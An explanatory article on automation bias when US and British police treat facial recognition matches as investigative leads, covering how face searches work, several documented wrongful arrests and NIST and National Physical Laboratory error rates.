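# Automation bias when police treat a facial recognition match as an investigative lead

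## How a face search becomes a police lead

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Among other uses, it helps police identify someone recorded on camera during a crime. They compare the picture with a database of photos of people whose names they already know, and the software returns the faces that resemble it most. About one in ten US police departments uses the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

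Departments commonly tell their officers that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not identify anyone or justify an arrest. Analysts and detectives have to check the match first, but they may approve what the software suggests without much scrutiny. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and first studied it in simulated cockpits.

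### From camera still to candidate list

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. It was the first publicly known wrongful arrest to follow a false match, a search result that identifies two different people as the same person. His lawsuit made the records public, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the search from them.

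A surveillance camera had filmed the thief, and the footage yielded three stills. A probe image is a picture of an unknown person that police submit to a search. These probes had few pixels on the face, and their quality was assessed as "poor", but the search went ahead. A person therefore makes the first decision, which is whether the picture is worth searching. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) gives that decision to its specialist face unit. Under NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a patrol guide procedure from March 2020, the detective on the case uploads the images with a request, and an investigator in the face unit confirms that the purpose is permitted and picks the probe. The investigator can also reject the images and invite the detective to submit better ones.

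Someone may then edit the probe. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department's current policy, permits only brightness correction, cropping and rotation, and prohibits changes that affect biometric identifiers. A limit like this makes sense because the software treats a chin that an editor painted in the same as one the camera recorded, so the search will favour people who resemble the edit.

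The next steps are automatic. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face and usually straightens and resizes it. A feature extractor, today a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score. Developers train the network on many pictures of many people so that two pictures of the same person score higher than pictures of different people.

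Commercial developers keep their templates secret, but published models show how a comparison can work. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), an experiment on witness line-ups, the researchers used an open model called ArcFace and scored each pair of templates by cosine similarity. If p is the probe's template and g the template of a face in the database, the score is

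s(p, g) = (p · g) / (|p| |g|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1.

That score measures how closely two pictures resemble each other, not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on information that the comparator lacks, such as whether the offender is in the database. Some systems print a "confidence level" beside each match, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that these levels may not correspond to true probabilities either. A low score can result from different faces or from a bad picture of the right face.

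The algorithm also works from small images, typically between 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels according to the National Academies, which are too coarse to show skin pores or individual hairs. Human examiners want far larger images, because a mole that is visible in one photograph and missing from the other can rule a person out. An analyst with a good probe image may therefore have evidence that the algorithm never processed, though this advantage mostly disappears when the probe is a grainy still.

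The software repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery, the database of identified people. Galleries vary widely in whom they include. The Michigan gallery in the Williams search held about 49 million images, including arrest photos and current and expired driver's licence photos. The NYPD's holds only arrest and parole photos, so a New Yorker with no arrest record should never turn up as a candidate. If the offender has no record, any candidate the search returns will be someone else.

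A face search returns a candidate list of faces from the gallery, usually in order of score. In the Detroit case, two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current licence photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list.

### Why the list is never empty

An operator can generally set the maximum number of candidates to return and a threshold score below which the system reports no match. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) calls these R and T. A face enters the list if its score is among the R highest and is at least T. At T = 0, the threshold excludes nobody.

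The system then ranks the gallery photographs by their resemblance to the face being searched, and one of them always comes first. A search for a person who is not in the gallery, called a target-absent search, returns R candidates just as a search for an enrolled person does, and all R are wrong. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the false positive identification rate of such a set-up at 100%. Even a perfect algorithm would have the same rate, because the settings make every search return R candidates.

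The person reading the list cannot tell whether the offender is in the gallery. An investigator with surveillance footage has no way to know beforehand whether the subject was ever enrolled, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. A larger gallery is more likely to include the offender, but it also contains more strangers who look like the offender.

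Setting a minimum score for a match, called a threshold, works very well on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory found a range of thresholds at which one algorithm made no errors of either kind. But poor images lower the scores of true matches. Pangelinan and colleagues fixed a threshold using clear mugshots and then searched with degraded versions. At worst, the algorithm recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery, though it still rejected nearly all of those who were not. A detective searching with a blurred still would almost always get no match. NIST accordingly describes after-the-event investigation as a search with the threshold at zero and human review "always".

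A retrospective face search starts from a picture that nobody can retake, of a person who is not present, and it always produces names. Other uses of facial recognition work differently. One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity by comparing two pictures and answering yes or no, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. It does not search for lookalikes. Live facial recognition compares people passing a camera with a watchlist. Most of them are not on the list, so operators set a high threshold, and the usual correct result is no alert. In operator-initiated facial recognition, British police photograph someone in the street and search the picture at once. The person is in front of the officer, who can take another photo if the first is poor.

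### From candidate list to arrest

An analyst then reviews the list. In the Williams case, a Michigan State Police image analyst worked from the poor probe image and two lists of 243 faces, and reported several features consistent with Williams's photo. NYPD analysts compare eyes, ears, noses, mouths, hairlines, scars and tattoos. An analyst can conclude that nobody on the list matches, or that the image is too poor to decide. Merino and colleagues note that guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents large police departments, call this review "arguably the most important" step.

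Analysts may see information about a candidate beyond the face. Under the 2020 NYPD procedure, the face unit's investigator also ran a background check on the likely match, reviewing available information about the person and the details of the case, before passing the candidate to a colleague for peer review. Under the 2026 policy, the requesting detective makes this check, although the department still counts a background investigation as part of the complete face analysis. The peer reviewer receives a candidate whom a colleague has already chosen, so the review falls short of blind verification, in which a second examiner makes the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion.

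A supervisor makes the unit's final decision. A supervisor who disagrees with the investigator sends them back to keep looking, and if no candidate remains, the detective gets a negative report. British practice is similar. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, a trained operator reviews the images most similar to the probe from the Police National Database, a shared library of custody photos, and passes any match to an investigating officer for further checks.

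A face search returns a list of candidates, but the detective receives only one. The NYPD's "possible match report" contains the probe image and a notice that the match alone does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest or a warrant. The department's description of the report does not mention a similarity score, a rank or other candidates. Face unit staff must upload the search results to the case file, so the detective can presumably find them, but the procedure does not require the detective to look. To a detective who does not check, a candidate who ranked ninth of 243 can look much the same as one who ranked first.

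The detective then decides how to investigate further. One common step is a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at a set of photographs, often six in the United States, and tries to pick out the offender. One photo shows the suspect and the others show people the police do not suspect. The witness knows nothing about the candidate list. Because the software selected the suspect for looking like the offender, an innocent suspect may resemble the offender more closely than anyone else in the set. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images and took the highest-scoring wrong person from each to see how line-up decisions change as the gallery grows.

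Some detectives compare the match with the footage themselves, which adds another opinion about the same face. Independent corroboration is evidence that links the suspect to the crime without relying on the suspect's face, such as location records, fingerprints or stolen goods. The NYPD procedure requires "corroborating information" but does not list what qualifies.

If the detective seeks a warrant, a judge or magistrate makes the final decision, normally based on the detective's sworn written account. The judge has less information than anyone else in the chain, and won't know the quality of the still, the length of the candidate list or how the line-up came about unless the detective describes them.

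### What "investigative lead only" means

Agencies word this restriction in much the same way. In a joint report on biometric technology, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security advise police to use candidates "only as an investigative lead" and never as the sole basis for identification. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center is a state office that runs searches for other agencies, and its *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* applies the same restriction to the results it sends out. In substance, a match can justify asking questions about a person, but the grounds for arrest must come from other evidence.

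Police probably call a match an "investigative lead" partly because a search that always returns a list of names, most of them wrong, cannot serve as identification. The phrase is also legally convenient. Police may follow up an anonymous tip without proving that the caller is reliable, and the Indiana centre treats probe images of unknown suspects as tips. Garvie (2023), writing for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, notes that leads do not have to meet the standard of evidence in court. Calling a match a lead therefore lets a department use the software without first establishing how often the whole process, including the analyst's review, picks the wrong person.

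People disagree about how much protection this gives. Merino and colleagues argue that critics who blame the software for wrongful arrests misunderstand its intended role, which is to support an ordinary investigation. They add that in the known cases police often skipped ordinary steps such as checking alibis. Garvie, who calls facial recognition a lead "only on paper", argues that an investigator who doesn't know how reliable a lead is cannot judge how much more work it needs. Both attribute the failure to what people do after the search, and Garvie's point explains why a conscientious detective might still do too little.

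The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone solely on facial recognition results. That can be true even when the only other evidence is a witness picking the software's candidate from a line-up.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The process relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that human review alone is enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur in the hard cases, where people may be unable to correct them. Automation bias can also cause people to miss errors they could otherwise have caught.

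Research on automation bias began with aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, studied what happens when crews get computerised aids that are usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

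Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always correct. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted. Students followed that advice 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

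The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. It helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The harm was concentrated in the events where the aid failed. Similarly, a face search could improve a police department's detective work on average while reviewers still accept its worst mistakes.

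It is unclear how far these numbers apply to face analysts. The participants were students juggling several tasks under time pressure, whereas a face analyst has training and can take as long as the case allows. On the other hand, the students could check an infallible gauge at a glance, and an analyst has nothing equivalent on the screen.

In later studies Skitka asked why people follow bad advice from an automated aid. They might stop looking for other evidence, like a detective who never checks the suspect's alibi, or they might see contrary evidence and discount it, like a detective who checks the alibi and decides that the witness must be lying. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, traced both omission and commission errors largely to how people direct their attention. They concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training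 and instructions do not prevent them. This is a problem for the lead-only rule, because the notice at the bottom of a match report is an instruction.

In a face search, an analyst or detective commits a commission error by accepting a wrong candidate. Omission errors are easier to overlook. Software without a threshold gives no warning that the offender may be missing from the gallery, and a reviewer who relies on it may never raise the possibility. Reviewers can also miss a photo's absence from the candidate list, because no system flags it. Williams's current licence photo was in the gallery but did not make either list, which is at least a reason to doubt the match to his old one.

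Two other biases can produce the same wrongful arrest. Contextual bias is the influence of case information on a judgement that should rest on the images alone. An analyst who learns that a candidate has convictions for theft may see a stronger likeness in the face, even if a colleague found the photo by hand. Confirmation bias is the search for evidence that supports an existing belief. It can also occur without software, as when a detective who has settled on a suspect looks for witnesses who will agree and does not check the phone records that could clear him. One bias can strengthen another. For example, a high rank may make an analyst lean towards a candidate, the candidate's record may strengthen that impression, and the detective who receives the name may then set out to prove that the candidate is guilty.

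## What investigators did in the documented wrongful arrests

Human review failed most clearly in the cases where police arrested someone whom software had wrongly suggested. Court filings and press reports describe, in varying detail, what the search returned, what police did next and what evidence against the match they had or could have obtained. Most of these accounts come from the people arrested or their lawyers, and some of the lawsuits are unresolved.

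### Why the counts differ

In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. That spring Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that has represented several of those arrested, counted fourteen. The ACLU raised its total to fifteen in June, after the arrest of a North Carolina man, Jalil Richardson, became public.

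At least two more cases belong on the list, bringing the total to at least seventeen. In September 2026 the Florida Trib, a news site, published an investigation into the arrest of a Jacksonville father whom it calls Nick. In November a federal judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his 2024 arrest go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

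The totals differ partly because cases take a long time to surface. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing over his own arrest, gives the month of arrest and the month of the first press report for twelve other cases. The gap ranged from two months to almost five years, and in half of the cases it was eleven months or more. Any count for 2025 or 2026 is therefore probably too low. Compilers can also lag behind press reports. The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of at least nine cases in March 2026, but by Dillon's dates, ten of these cases were public before that month.

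The totals also depend on which cases are counted. The ACLU includes Jason Killinger, whom a casino's own system flagged, and Kimberlee Williams, whose name came from an unidentified member of a mailing list. A count limited to police searches would leave out Killinger and perhaps Williams. The ACLU does not include Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale after an analyst sent officers his photo and criminal history. Lynch maintained that the software had the wrong man, but he could not obtain the records he needed to challenge the search, so nobody has established whether the match was false. These totals cover only the United States, but British police have also made at least one such arrest, that of Alvi Choudhury.

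### Robert Williams and Kimberlee Williams

After the facial recognition search in Robert Williams's case, Detroit police put his photo in a line-up. A security contractor who had seen the thief only on video chose it, so the line-up effectively compared Williams's face with the same footage again. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours. The warning signs were all in the search, including the poor still and Williams's low rank among the candidates.

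Yu and Wessler recall that when the ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021, supporters of the technology called the arrest an isolated mistake. Around that time, police in Oklahoma detained a woman based on another false match.

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank took an image of the offender from security footage and sent it to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photo.

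The information became vaguer each time the bank's investigator passed it on. Police in Montgomery County learned that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the Montgomery County case. A detective reading that message might well have thought that someone who knew her had identified her.

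According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives compared the offender's picture with Williams's photo, thought the two women looked alike, and did nothing further to confirm the match. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, though location-tagged social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. A fraudulent cheque had a name on it that did not belong to any of the account holders, and they did not investigate that name. When they applied for warrants, they did not tell the court about the face search.

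In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base, where a routine identity check revealed the warrants. She spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland. After prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in December without a phone or money, halfway across the country from her home.

### Robert Dillon

Dillon's complaint contains the most detailed account of what an officer did after receiving a match. It quotes the officer's notes and warrant application, so those parts are easy to verify. Other parts are alleged on "information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

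Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning an officer viewed the surveillance footage and took two pictures with his phone. They show a low-resolution face, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon believes that the officer photographed a computer screen and that police later used these pictures, or others no better, as the probe images.

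A week later the lead investigator interviewed the restaurant's manager. The manager had been busy that night and had not followed the whole encounter, but she knew the man as a regular customer. Dillon alleges that the investigator never asked the restaurant for older footage of him. The man had also picked up an order that he had not placed at the counter, so the restaurant may have had his phone number or payment details. Dillon alleges that nobody asked for those either.

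On 27 November the investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and replied on 15 December. The investigator recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not mention how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the images were, and did not warn that the result was only a lead.

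The 93% was presumably a similarity score, not a probability, and it isn't clear which software produced it. In his original *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, Dillon identified the system as FACES, a Florida police database that held more than 38 million images in 2022. In the July version, he no longer identifies the system or sues the sheriff who runs FACES.

The investigator called Dillon the same afternoon. By Dillon's account, the investigator said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced that Dillon was the man. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and that he would cooperate with his local police. The investigator repeated that he was convinced. Dillon alleges that the investigator did not record the call in the case file.

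On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. Her confidence should have worried the investigator, because she recognised the man as a regular customer, and Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, was very unlikely to be one. If she was right about how she knew the man, she had probably picked the wrong photo.

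The day before the line-up, the investigator had asked for licence plate reader data on Dillon's two vehicles. The results came two days after the line-up and showed that no reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident or on the days before and after. This is fairly weak evidence that Dillon was elsewhere, since a driver can miss the readers or travel in someone else's car. But it was the investigator's only check on Dillon's whereabouts, and it did not support the match.

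The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. His application included the 93% figure. It also described the man the manager had chosen as the same one the sergeant had identified with facial recognition, so the judge could easily have seen two pieces of evidence where there was really one. According to Dillon, the application left out:

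- the result of the licence plate search;
- his denial and his scar;
- the distance to his home, and the manager's statement that the man was a regular;
- the quality of the images;
- the department's own rule that search results are "strictly investigative leads".

A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that prosecutors later dropped the charges and that no police agency has apologised.

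### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition software to link Angela Lipps to the suspect in a bank fraud. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records place her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. Fargo police have admitted to some errors, though the city is contesting her lawsuit.

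Lipps remained in Tennessee until October, while the authorities there also dealt with a probation matter, and was then taken to North Dakota. She could not post the $100,000 bail. The case against her ended on Christmas Eve, after she had spent about six months in jail. She is now suing the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that police used the search result as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

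The police department at first denied wrongdoing. At a press conference in March 2026, then-chief Dave Zibolski acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that officers should not have used the facial recognition tool. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the fraud investigation was still open. In court, the city denies all her allegations and wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

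Zibolski's admission shows that the police department itself came to regard the investigation as deficient, but it does not explain why the detective trusted the match.

### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

The sheriff's office that ran the search in Dillon's case has made at least two wrongful arrests of its own. In one case, a man bought a car in April 2025 from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, learned that it was stolen and reported the crime. Investigators ran footage from the car park through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as a possible match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Dillon's complaint, investigators also used a photo line-up.

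Richardson's wife told Action News Jax, a local television station, that an officer gave the software's 85% match as the reason for the charge. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reported that Richardson's time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says nobody had contacted him to find out whether he had even been in Florida. The sheriff's office responded that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators", according to Common Dreams.

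The Florida Trib investigated the other arrest. Nick, a 38-year-old father of two, lived in Jacksonville, so distance could not have ruled him out. A deputy arrested and interrogated him after a sting operation against adults who solicit children online, a crime he had not committed. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) attributes the arrest to the deputy's reliance on facial recognition instead of a full investigation. A court separated Nick from his daughter for a time, and the ordeal cost him $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026).

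Local prosecutors did not add the deputy to their Brady list, which names officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. Their spokesman said the list is generally for dishonesty or arrests, "not for mistakes". Prosecutors may be right to treat honest errors differently from lies, but their decision means a defence lawyer in the deputy's next case will not learn of the error from the list.

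### Jason Killinger

On 17 September 2023, surveillance software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer to someone the casino regarded as a trespasser. Security staff handcuffed him and called the police. The customer, evidently Killinger, showed officers a Real ID, an identity card that meets federal security standards. The officers believed the software over the card, according to *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a post on the blog The Civil Rights Lawyer that also covers this arrest.

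This was much easier than a search with an old still image, because the man was standing in front of the officers, who could question him and check his papers before deciding anything.

### Failures across the cases

The table groups the ACLU's cases by what went wrong, and many appear more than once. It draws on the accounts above, Yu and Wessler, and Dillon's complaint.

| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
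| Police searched with a poor image | Robert Williams; Robert Dillon (alleged) |
| Police overlooked a visible difference | Michael Oliver, Detroit, whose arms were covered in tattoos; Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, who was eight months pregnant; Trevis Williams, New York, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect; Robert Dillon, who had a facial scar (alleged) |
| Police did not check an alibi or location, or disregarded it | Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, who was miles away and could prove it; Randal Quran Reid, arrested in Georgia on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been; Kimberlee Williams; Robert Dillon; Angela Lipps; Jalil Richardson |
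| A witness picked the software's candidate from a line-up | Robert Williams; Michael Oliver; Porcha Woodruff; Robert Dillon; Jalil Richardson |
| An officer's own comparison of the faces served as confirmation | Nijeer Parks; Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland; Kimberlee Williams |
| Police hid the search from the judge or left out its weaknesses | Kimberlee Williams (hidden); Robert Dillon (weaknesses left out, as alleged) |

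The ACLU's fifteen also include Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix and Beau Burgess in Orlando.

According to Dillon's complaint, more than half of the fifteen cases involved line-ups. In the rest, an officer usually confirmed the match by comparing the two faces. Dillon's lawyers call the pattern "materially identical" in all the cases they describe: a search, a visual identification, then an arrest without meaningful corroboration. They have reason to stress the similarities because they want to show that earlier arrests had put the police on notice of the danger. But the cases differ in important ways. For example, Killinger's identity card and Parks's pending fingerprint results called for quite different checks.

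### Automation bias or poor investigation?

Lawyers and journalists often attribute these arrests to automation bias, and Dillon's complaint uses the term. Showing that automation bias led officers to believe a match would require evidence that they gave the name more weight because it came from software, and would have checked it more carefully if it had come from another source, such as an anonymous caller. None of these cases allows that comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

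Killinger's arrest fits automation bias best, since an identity card is about the closest thing a police officer has to the reliable gauges in Skitka's flight simulator. But an officer might have doubted the card because people carry false papers, or because casino staff were saying that this was the man.

In Richardson's case, an officer reportedly gave the score as his reason for the charge. If the report is accurate, it is strong evidence that he relied on the software. However, the report became public through Richardson's wife, and the officer may have mentioned only the most impressive part of his evidence.

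Dillon's case is more informative because it has a timeline. The investigator said he was convinced on the day the 93% figure arrived, before the line-up and the licence plate search, which suggests that the figure strongly influenced him. But he also said he was comparing the mugshot with the footage, and because false matches tend to resemble the offender, that comparison could persuade even an unbiased officer.

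The same timeline is the best evidence that the investigator's work was poor for reasons other than automation bias. More than a month passed between the investigator's interview with the manager and the email from the sheriff's office. If Dillon's allegations are right, the investigator did not ask for older footage or the order records in that time. Automation bias cannot explain those omissions, because no software had suggested a name yet. An investigator who neglects obvious leads before a facial recognition search will probably neglect them afterwards too.

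Confirmation bias explains what the investigator did next better than automation bias does. He sought evidence about Dillon's vehicles but kept to his theory when that evidence failed to support it. By then a witness had also chosen Dillon, so the investigator may have been defending a conclusion that no longer seemed to depend on the software. Dillon alleges that the investigator left the evidence out of the warrant application knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. That would be misconduct, and a remedy for automation bias would do little to prevent it.

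Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a facial recognition error can spread among people who may not know the software was used. If the detectives in the second and third counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her, their mistake was to trust a bank investigator and another police force. In Parks's case, police seem to have acted out of haste. They did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else, and they might have been just as hasty after a mistaken tip from a neighbour.

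Officers may also have reasoned sensibly from bad information, which is Garvie's worry about leads of unknown reliability. According to Dillon, the investigator in his case received a high percentage with no other candidates and no warning. Whoever supplies such a figure is partly to blame if an officer believes it. Even so, the investigator could have asked what the percentage meant, and nothing suggests that he did.

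Automation bias alone would not explain why the cases cluster. Three of the seventeen come from Detroit, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search or made the arrest in another three. A general human tendency should affect officers everywhere, so local habits, training or supervision probably matter as well. The clustering could also arise because these agencies run more searches, or because one exposed case encourages reporters and lawyers to look for others nearby.

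Together, the cases are good evidence of poor investigation but only suggestive evidence of automation bias. Merino and colleagues have a point when they blame skipped police work. But the software also contributed by giving careless officers a kind of suspect they would otherwise rarely have had. Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Dillon, Lipps and Richardson all lived far from the crimes, and police would have had little reason to think of them without a face search. Skipping an alibi check is risky even when the suspect is local and has a known link to the victim, but it is far more dangerous when the suspect is a stranger from another state whose only link to the crime is her face.

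### What cases found through lawsuits cannot show

All of these cases are on record because human review failed. When an analyst rejects a wrong candidate, or a detective checks an alibi and drops the lead, no lawsuit or news story follows. We therefore cannot tell from a list of seventeen wrongful arrests how often reviewers catch the software's errors, or what share of arrests after a face search are mistaken.

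The list is also incomplete, and the missing cases probably differ from the known ones. People can't complain about a face search unless they learn that police used one, which is difficult when police leave it out of the warrant application. People who spent only a few hours in custody may not find a lawyer. Some innocent defendants may have pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner, and their cases would look like successes for the software.

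The known cases probably exaggerate how often a quick check would have exposed a false match. In the table's cases, evidence of innocence was often easy to find. Richardson had time cards, for example, and Lipps had bank records. People with such records are much more likely to clear their names than someone who was at home alone on the night of the crime. An innocent suspect who lived near the crime and had no alibi would be harder to protect, and less likely to appear on the ACLU's list.

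Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, as Yu and Wessler note, though several recent cases involve white people. The software may make more false matches for Black faces, but police may also search for Black suspects more often, or use galleries of arrest photos in which Black people are overrepresented. Researchers can't separate these causes with only seventeen cases. They need tests in which they know the true identity of everyone in the pictures.

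## How often the algorithms err, and for whom

Benchmark testers know who is in every picture, so they can count an algorithm's mistakes over thousands or millions of searches. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory tests systems that British police use or plan to use.

### Three error rates

NIST's slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) define the main measures. The false match rate, which describes single comparisons, is how often photos of two different people score at or above the threshold.

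The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one person at or above the threshold. A search counts as one error whether it returns one stranger or fifty.

The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The figures below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The miss rates are 100% minus the hit rates the laboratory published.

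| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more of every hundred enrolled people, but 2.7% of searches for people who are not enrolled then return a wrong name. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds less than one more enrolled person per hundred and raises that error rate to a third.

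These thresholds apply only to this product, because developers choose their own scales. NIST gives examples that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case therefore means little unless the reader knows which software produced it.

Gallery size matters because every extra face is another chance of a false match. A target-absent search avoids a false positive only if all N faces in the gallery score below the threshold. If each comparison is independent and has the same false match rate (FMR), the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is

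FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps photos of 500 known cheats and sets its system to a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 will set off an alarm, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day should expect five false alarms daily.

Police galleries are large. The Michigan gallery searched in the Robert Williams case held 49 million images. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that gallery would put about 49 strangers above the threshold. To limit false positives to one search in a thousand, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 49 billion.

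The formula does not fit every algorithm. Some adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery, and others search an index without comparing the probe with every face. For some of these algorithms, the false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A police department therefore can't reliably predict the errors of a gallery search from a test on pairs of photos.

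### Mugshots and harder images

The best algorithms rarely fail on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in NIST searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed about one enrolled person in 2,000 when the threshold was set to give a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. Errors on this task fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025.

In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 algorithm had made in a test on visa and border photos.

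In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed what current software can do with difficult pictures. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then had ten algorithms search for it using other pictures of himself. They ranked him first, with a high score, even from a picture in deep shadow and another with his head turned 90 degrees. A few pictures were still too hard. He didn't appear in the top 50 results for one, and only one algorithm found him from another, at rank 15. Photos of one man can't establish an error rate, but they show that a search with a bad picture can now succeed.

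Results also depend heavily on the age of the software. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily.

In its 2020 report on gallery searches, NIST attributed the algorithms' low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2019) had warned that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. It considered human review necessary in those cases.

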